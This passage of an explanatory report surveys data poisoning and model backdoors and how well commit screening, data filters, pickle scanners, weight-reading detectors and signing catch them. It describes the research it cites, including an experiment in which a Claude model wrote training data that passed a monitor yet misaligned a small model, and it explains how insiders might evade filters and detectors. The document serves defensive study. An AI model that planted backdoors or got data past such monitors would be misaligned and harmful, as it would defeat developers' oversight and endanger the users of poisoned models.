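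The 13-billion-parameter model was about as easy to poison as the smallest, although it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. In earlier studies, researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of the data in the main experiments, where each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

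| Weights in the model | Training data, in tokens | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

A screen based on the size of a change would almost never catch shares this small. At roughly four bytes per token, the largest dataset would take up about a terabyte and the 250 documents about 1.7 megabytes. A company could apply Anomalicious's test of two standard deviations to the sizes in its DVC pointers. An otherwise average update with the 250 documents added would then count as an outlier only if the standard deviation were 0.85 megabytes or less, which is under a millionth of the dataset. Adding a batch of web pages or removing duplicates would normally change the size by far more than that. The test would also get weaker as datasets grew, since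 the number of poisoned documents would stay about the same.

An outsider could also carry out the attack. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that outsiders could alter about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset, by editing Wikipedia. That is more than 1,000 times the poisoned share of their largest model's training data.

The experiment does not show how much harm 250 documents could do. In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a model into a useful assistant. They also gave a 6.9-billion-weight model a backdoor that switched its language from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

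They did find the same pattern in fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller dataset) with a more serious backdoor, which made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

A more recent study, by researchers at two American universities and Anthropic, did test whether a backdoor survives later training. According to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), they poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train models of up to 4 billion weights, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that can run commands. The backdoor survived. For 92.7% of test prompts containing the trigger, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries, so the success rate for a single try could be as low as 3%. The agents never produced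 the command in response to ordinary requests.

But 0.1% is about 600 times the poisoned share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Neither study shows that a few hundred documents could create a backdoor that both survives post-training and does something dangerous.

### Would reading the data help?

People cannot read enough training data to reliably find the poisoned documents. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset in the 250-document study holds about 260 million of them. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned documents.

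A language model could read all 260 billion tokens once for about $26,000, assuming a price of 10 cents per million tokens. False alarms would matter much less than they do for commits, because a company can throw away a suspicious document without asking anyone to investigate it. A filter with the 0.03% false-positive rate that Datadog reports for code changes would discard about 78,000 harmless documents, a negligible loss.

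The filter also would not have to be perfect. If it removed 60% of 250 poisoned documents, 100 would remain, which was too few to work in the experiment. An attacker could plant more than 250, but the filter would still make the attack harder. Text that teaches a model to write gibberish is presumably among the easier kinds of poisoned text to recognise.

Poisoned training data is hard to detect because it doesn't have to look harmful. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its training data. They told a Claude model to write data that would pass the monitor but make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in ways its developers did not want. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts.

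The researchers call the test deliberately one-sided. Claude could practise against the monitor, which is only one of the company's defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models. An outsider who posts text on the web would rarely get to practise like this, but an employee might. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that a company could limit who knows how its data filter works. Logging each use of the filter might also help, since practising against it takes many attempts.

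In other cases, even a careful reader would find nothing in the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who fine-tuned one model on lists of numbers from another model that had been told to be obsessed with cats. The first model sometimes became fond of cats too, although the numbers did not mention them. If a preference can pass between models this way, perhaps a harmful trait could too.

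Nief and colleagues, however, found the effect fragile and concluded that it is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. In the publicly available models they tested, it appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment with wolves instead of cats, the model mentioned a wolf in 9% of its answers before fine-tuning and 50% afterwards, but only 13% when the researchers removed the system prompt it had seen in training. They could not examine the OpenAI models in which the 2025 study also found the effect, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

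Signals that no single document contains may still be detectable. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) reports that asking language models to judge documents can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the text, but is much harder when the signal is faint and spread across the dataset. In a controlled test, the paper's own method identified the hidden trait without the trait being specified in advance. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) estimates how strongly each training example influences the model's behaviour, on the grounds that poisoned examples are often indistinguishable from clean ones.

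Checking each dataset separately can also miss poisoned data whose effect grows when it is mixed with clean data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on poisoned data alone, and it gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much as it did before fine-tuning. When only a fifth of the data was poisoned and the rest was clean, the rate rose to 16%. This rise appeared only under a particular prompt, and the rate did not change under an ordinary assistant prompt.

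A company that tested the poisoned dataset by training a model on it could therefore conclude that the dataset was harmless. The clean dataset really would be harmless. Two people might add the datasets months apart, in commits that gave a reviewer no reason to connect them. The effect is still modest, and Clarke and colleagues have shown it only in small models with datasets they built for the purpose.

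Their result does not fit well with some official advice. When there are few poisoned examples, the NSA guidance suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" them so that the model forgets them. Mixing in more clean data made little difference in the 250-document study and strengthened the backdoor in theirs. The advice may still have some value for training done after the poisoning, as in the experiment with German.

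### Screening the records instead

Companies can keep much better records of their data than a commit log provides, including where each item came from, who changed it, and which accounts opened or replaced it. These records are also metadata, and a screening tool could check them for some of the same signs as commits, such as a person changing a dataset for the first time.

The NSA guidance recommends an append-only record, which people can add to but not rewrite. Whoever revises a dataset signs the revision with a cryptographic key, and every lasting change to an item becomes a new entry. The system verifies the database's certificate before each training run and stops the run if the check fails. The aim is that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". The guidance names insiders among the threats and recommends that companies protect data against them from the moment it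 arrives.

Such a system should expose someone who secretly overwrites a storage folder, a change that a commit log would not record. It would help less against an employee who openly adds poisoned data as part of their job, because the signature would be valid and the fingerprint would only show whether the data had changed since it was added.

Screening these records might still be more practical than screening commits. A team probably replaces its main datasets far less often than it changes its code, so a person could ask about every replacement. The 250 documents would also be easy to read in full if they were added separately from an unfamiliar source, because they total only a few times the length of a typical novel. But automated jobs do much of the work in a data pipeline, so the records will not help much unless they include who started each job and who last edited its code, as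 well as the job's account.

Records of where training data came from are particularly useful when reading the data doesn't reveal a problem. For example, nobody can see a model's fondness for cats in a list of numbers it produced, but a record can identify the model. If that model turns out to have an unwanted trait, the company can find and remove everything it wrote. Forethought suggests that AI companies might add data generated midway through training only if they have tracked and vetted its origin.

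The NSA guidance does not measure how often such records catch an attack. According to the former colleagues, login records at ByteDance helped identify a suspect, but only after someone had noticed that something was wrong.

With poisoned data, that first step may never happen. The guidance advises companies to monitor a model's performance and suspect an attack if it changes abruptly, since gradual changes more likely come from ordinary shifts in the model's input data. A backdoor like the one in the 250-document study would cause neither kind of change until someone used the trigger.

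## What can it see in model files and the scripts that load them?

Commit screening can detect when someone adds a file capable of running code, so it is fairly useful against ordinary malware in model files and loading scripts. It is much weaker against harmful behaviour in the weights, because the commit shows only that someone replaced one large file of numbers with another.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction between hiding a program in a model file and altering the model's weights. The hidden program is meant to run on the computer that loads the model. Malware scanners look for such programs, but altering the weights doesn't add one.

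### Files that run code when opened

Pickle is Python's standard format for saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object, and these instructions can make Python load and run almost any function on the machine. Developers find this convenient because a saved model may contain complicated objects as well as numbers. But an attacker can use the same instructions to run a command, so opening the file can be enough to let the attacker steal passwords.

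The safetensors format, first released in September 2022 according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), has no such instructions. A safetensors file holds the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so the program that reads it has nothing to execute. This protects the computer that loads the file, but a backdoored model is still backdoored after someone converts it to safetensors.

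Pickle remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Hugging Face scans the files that people upload. Of the 8,859 pickle files with a scan result, it had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues count all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless in their own tests, so every use of the most serious label in this sample seems to have been a false alarm. Attackers have uploaded malicious pickle files to public hubs before, but such files would presumably be removed soonest from popular repositories.

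Harmless and malicious files are hard for scanners to tell apart because both can use the same functions. Qin and colleagues ran three existing scanners on a mix of harmless files and test attacks.

| Scanner | Share of files it could scan | Share of harmless files it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, traces what a file's instructions would do without running them, then assesses each risky step in context. In a test, it flagged all 92 malicious files and 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. At that rate, it would raise about 67 false alarms on the 9,544 pickle files in the Hugging Face sample, compared with roughly 2,400 for PickleScan. The researchers built both the scanner and the test set, so it may do worse against attacks they did not think of.

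Another approach is to block every instruction that is not on an approved list. This is safer but stops some harmless models from loading. PickleBall, a loader that works this way, blocked 51 of 252 harmless models in its developers' evaluation.

### Models that bring their own code

Some models need code as well as weights, for example because they use a component that standard software does not include. The repository then supplies its own loading code in Python files. If a user turns on the trust_remote_code setting, those files can run on their machine with the same access as any other program they start.

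Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. They also read developers' discussions of the setting that allows this code to run, and found that many thought it only allowed the software to read information about the model.

Model-file scanners help little here because they mainly examine saved files such as pickles. Siddiq and colleagues ran several and got no findings in the code that runs when a model loads. A search for known malware patterns flagged 7% of the repositories with custom code, but more than four-fifths of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format. The researchers saw no clear evidence of malware in these results. Hugging Face also gives some organisations a verified badge, which confirms their identity but doesn't mean anyone has checked their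 code.

Anyone who always loads the latest version of such a repository is in much the same position as Copay was with flatmap-stream. Pinning the version to one commit protects them if the owner later adds something harmful, but it also means they miss corrections.

The sensitive-file rule fits loading code better than it fits training code. Harmful loading code must be where the loading software will run it, and the main files often have recognisable names. On Hugging Face, many begin with "modeling_", "configuration_" or "tokenization_". Few repositories contain these files, so the first appearance of one is a useful signal. Another is the addition of a pickle file to a repository that previously held only safetensors. Neither signal depends on who made the change, so both could catch a trusted insider.

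A reviewer also has a reasonable chance of recognising the harm, because a loading script has to read files and set up a model but seldom needs to collect passwords or contact an unfamiliar server.

Anomalicious's default list of sensitive files would need changing first, since it includes .bin and .json but not Python files. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) found that .bin was the most common extension for model files on Hugging Face. In about 2.5 million commits, people edited config.json 184,631 times and pytorch_model.bin 137,669 times. Many routine edits would therefore trigger a rule that treats both as sensitive.

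File extensions also don't always show what a file contains. Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 suspected pickle files that had no valid scan result and found that 580 did not need pickle. Some security improvements can look suspicious too. Hugging Face has a tool that converts models to safetensors and submits the result as a pull request, so a helpful conversion can appear in the log as an outsider adding new weights.

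### What a replaced checkpoint looks like

A checkpoint's size depends on how many weights it holds and how precisely it stores them. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 14 gigabytes. Changing the values of one or all of the weights normally leaves an uncompressed file the same size. Tian Keyu's former colleagues say he added noise to LlamaGen's copy of T5, which could also have left the file's size unchanged.

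If the repository stores the checkpoint through Git LFS, the commit changes one line of a small pointer file. The change is the same size whether a developer has retrained the model for a month or an attacker has altered a single number, so the outlier rule cannot distinguish the two.

A commit's author and time can still help identify a suspicious checkpoint. If an automated training job normally saves a company's checkpoints, one uploaded by hand from an employee's account would be unusual, and a good reason to ask the employee what happened. But the metadata would look normal if the harmful change entered during training and the usual job saved the result.

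### Three commits and one author

Most published models have too little history for a baseline, because Anomalicious needs at least five commits. According to *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024), the median model repository on Hugging Face had three commits, and three-quarters had five or fewer.

By comparison, the npm projects that Gonzalez and colleagues screened had a median of 418 commits. Castaño and colleagues faced the same shortage of data when studying how one commit leads to the next, so they limited that analysis to models with at least 10 commits.

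The shortage of authors is just as serious. At least three-quarters of the model repositories had no more than one committer, and the maximum was 18. A sole author owns every file, so the ownership rule can never count against them. A tool could still compare each commit with the author's usual behavior, which might reveal a stolen account, but three commits are hardly enough to show what is usual.

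The graph method by Ganz and colleagues can learn what normal development looks like from other projects, which should help. But it raised many false alarms in some of the small repositories it was tested on. Training it on model repositories might work better, although many of these would have almost no links between people for it to learn from.

Dependency changes are a partial exception. Castaño and colleagues classified 235,128 commits from 50,000 models, and only 466 of them added a dependency. These commits are rare across the whole site, so a tool could treat one as unusual even in a repository with no history. A company's private model repositories may also have more authors and longer records than these public ones, many of which are probably one person's experiments.

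### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If the commit log does not reveal what changed in the weights, a company could examine the weights, but this will not always expose a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

They consider a classifier that gives one of two answers, such as approving or refusing a loan. The attacker trains the classifier and keeps a secret key k. For any input x, the key lets the attacker find a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

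h(x′) = −h(x)

Here h is the backdoored classifier, which outputs +1 or −1. In the loan example, the attacker could sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h from an honestly trained classifier noticeably better than by guessing.

The first theorem covers testers who can query the model but not look inside it. Like much of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If so, an attacker can take a classifier trained by any method and add a backdoor that these testers can't detect. The proof uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier changes its answer when part of the input is a valid signature, which a tester without the key has practically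 no chance of producing. Someone who could read the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

The second theorem is stronger because the tester may see all the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. But it applies only to a simple kind of model called random Fourier features:

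h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Training sets the weights wᵢ, while gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed. The attacker trains the model honestly on the correct data and tampers only with these random numbers, giving them a hidden pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the answer. A similar result holds for another network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

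Neither theorem shows that models in use contain such backdoors, or that an attacker could put a fully undetectable one in a modern language model. The second theorem depends on random numbers that stay fixed during training, but developers normally adjust a network's random starting values as they train it. Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept and leave open whether it could survive such adjustment. They also think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable.

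*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to some networks with many layers. The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. It is nearly undetectable even with unlimited computing power, because honest and backdoored models follow nearly the same probability distribution. The proof requires a random first layer that training leaves unchanged, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers within a limited range. Large language models do not usually meet these conditions.

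Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that someone without the key to the 2022 lattice-based construction can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as effectively as the key holder's. The backdoor therefore gives its owner less of an advantage than it first appears.

Other replies are attempts to get around the theorems. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), whose team includes two of the 2022 researchers, proves that defenders can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. The methods require the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure, which may not be the case for a task such as writing code.

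Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training on those examples can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. Such an attacker therefore cannot install a trigger rule that is impossible to learn. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and the argument does not cover an insider who edits the weights or tampers with the random numbers.

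### What detectors find in practice

Backdoors in published tests are usually much cruder than the ones in the theorems, and detectors find many of them. Microsoft's scanner relies partly on the fact that backdoored models tend to repeat the data that poisoned them, including pieces of the trigger. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%.

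Microsoft warns that its scanner works less well if the backdoor can produce many different outputs. Triggers that are topics instead of phrases may also be a problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger involved an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor.

The largest recent benchmark has about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) could recover the trigger from any model with an effective backdoor by trying about 24,000 candidates and ranking them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. But they had included the real trigger among the candidates, which a defender could not do. They conclude that no method they tried reliably reveals every backdoor.

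*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes the closest equivalent to reviewing a commit. A script compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and lists the words that the change affects most. A language model then reads this one-page summary and a short description of what the update should do, and decides whether the update also does something else that matters for security. The description serves much the same purpose as a commit message.

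Bulut tested this on a small model that writes code. The main backdoor made the model's code send its web requests to a different address when a trigger phrase appeared. Some updates changed all the main weights, while others were LoRA adapters, the small add-ons used in the subliminal-learning experiments. For comparison, the language model also reviewed a summary of how the update changed the small model's outputs on six ordinary tasks.

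| Type of update | Backdoors found from the weights | Backdoors found from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |

The review of the weights also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%). If one update in 1,000 contained a backdoor, only about 4% of the review's alerts would be correct. That might be tolerable, because a company probably replaces its models much less often than it changes its code.

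Detection also depended on the kind of backdoor. In 12 attempts, the method never found one that changed a single character of the address. When the description said that the main redirect was intended, the language model flagged only 1 of the 47 updates. Accepting an authorised change was correct, but an insider who can write the description could exploit this.

Other detectors can look for the trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models, which had a few hundred million weights each. The method was less reliable against backdoors designed to defeat it, and Bulut did not test any of those. An employee who knows which detector the company uses might be able to build a backdoor that evades it.

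### What a signature proves

Model signing helps protect a checkpoint after someone has approved it. Software computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and check it against the signature to see whether the file has changed since it was signed. This should reveal whether an attacker has swapped the checkpoint on a server or altered it during a download, unless the attacker can also sign the new version.

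The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has published a signing format for models that covers the hashes of the files in a model's folder. NVIDIA uses it for the models in its catalogue, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), but checking the signatures when a company deploys a model is still a manual step, and the signatures give no protection if the company skips it.

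A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and code that surround a model, which people often leave unsigned when they sign the weights. Signing the whole release and checking the signature each time the model runs would block that attack.

Build provenance is a record of how a file was made. SLSA, a common framework for such records, covers the system that built the file, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the file's dependencies (*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, 2026). For a checkpoint, a similar record could identify the training code, data and job that produced it.

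Provenance could have helped with some of the earlier attacks. Someone apparently published the last two malicious Ultralytics releases with a stolen publishing key, so those releases would presumably have lacked a valid record from the project's build system. The first two came from that build system after an attacker had tampered with it, so they could have had a genuine record.

Signatures and provenance cannot show that an authorised person acted honestly. Jia Tan had permission to publish XZ Utils, so a signature on the backdoored release would have been valid. An engineer who trains a backdoored model and signs it as part of their job would leave equally good records. Those records would help investigators work out who was responsible and which other models might be affected, but only once someone had a reason to investigate.

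The 2022 theorems also imply that provenance can't rule out a backdoor. A company could prove that the approved training code ran on the approved data, and the model could still have a backdoor if an attacker had chosen the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest taking those numbers from a source that the person training the model does not control. That would prevent this attack, but not one by an employee who put the backdoor in the approved code or data.

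A company can also require a second person to approve each release. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) lists two-person review among the requirements of SLSA's highest level. Such review makes it harder for one insider to act alone, if the second person has more information than a new hash and a colleague's description of the update.
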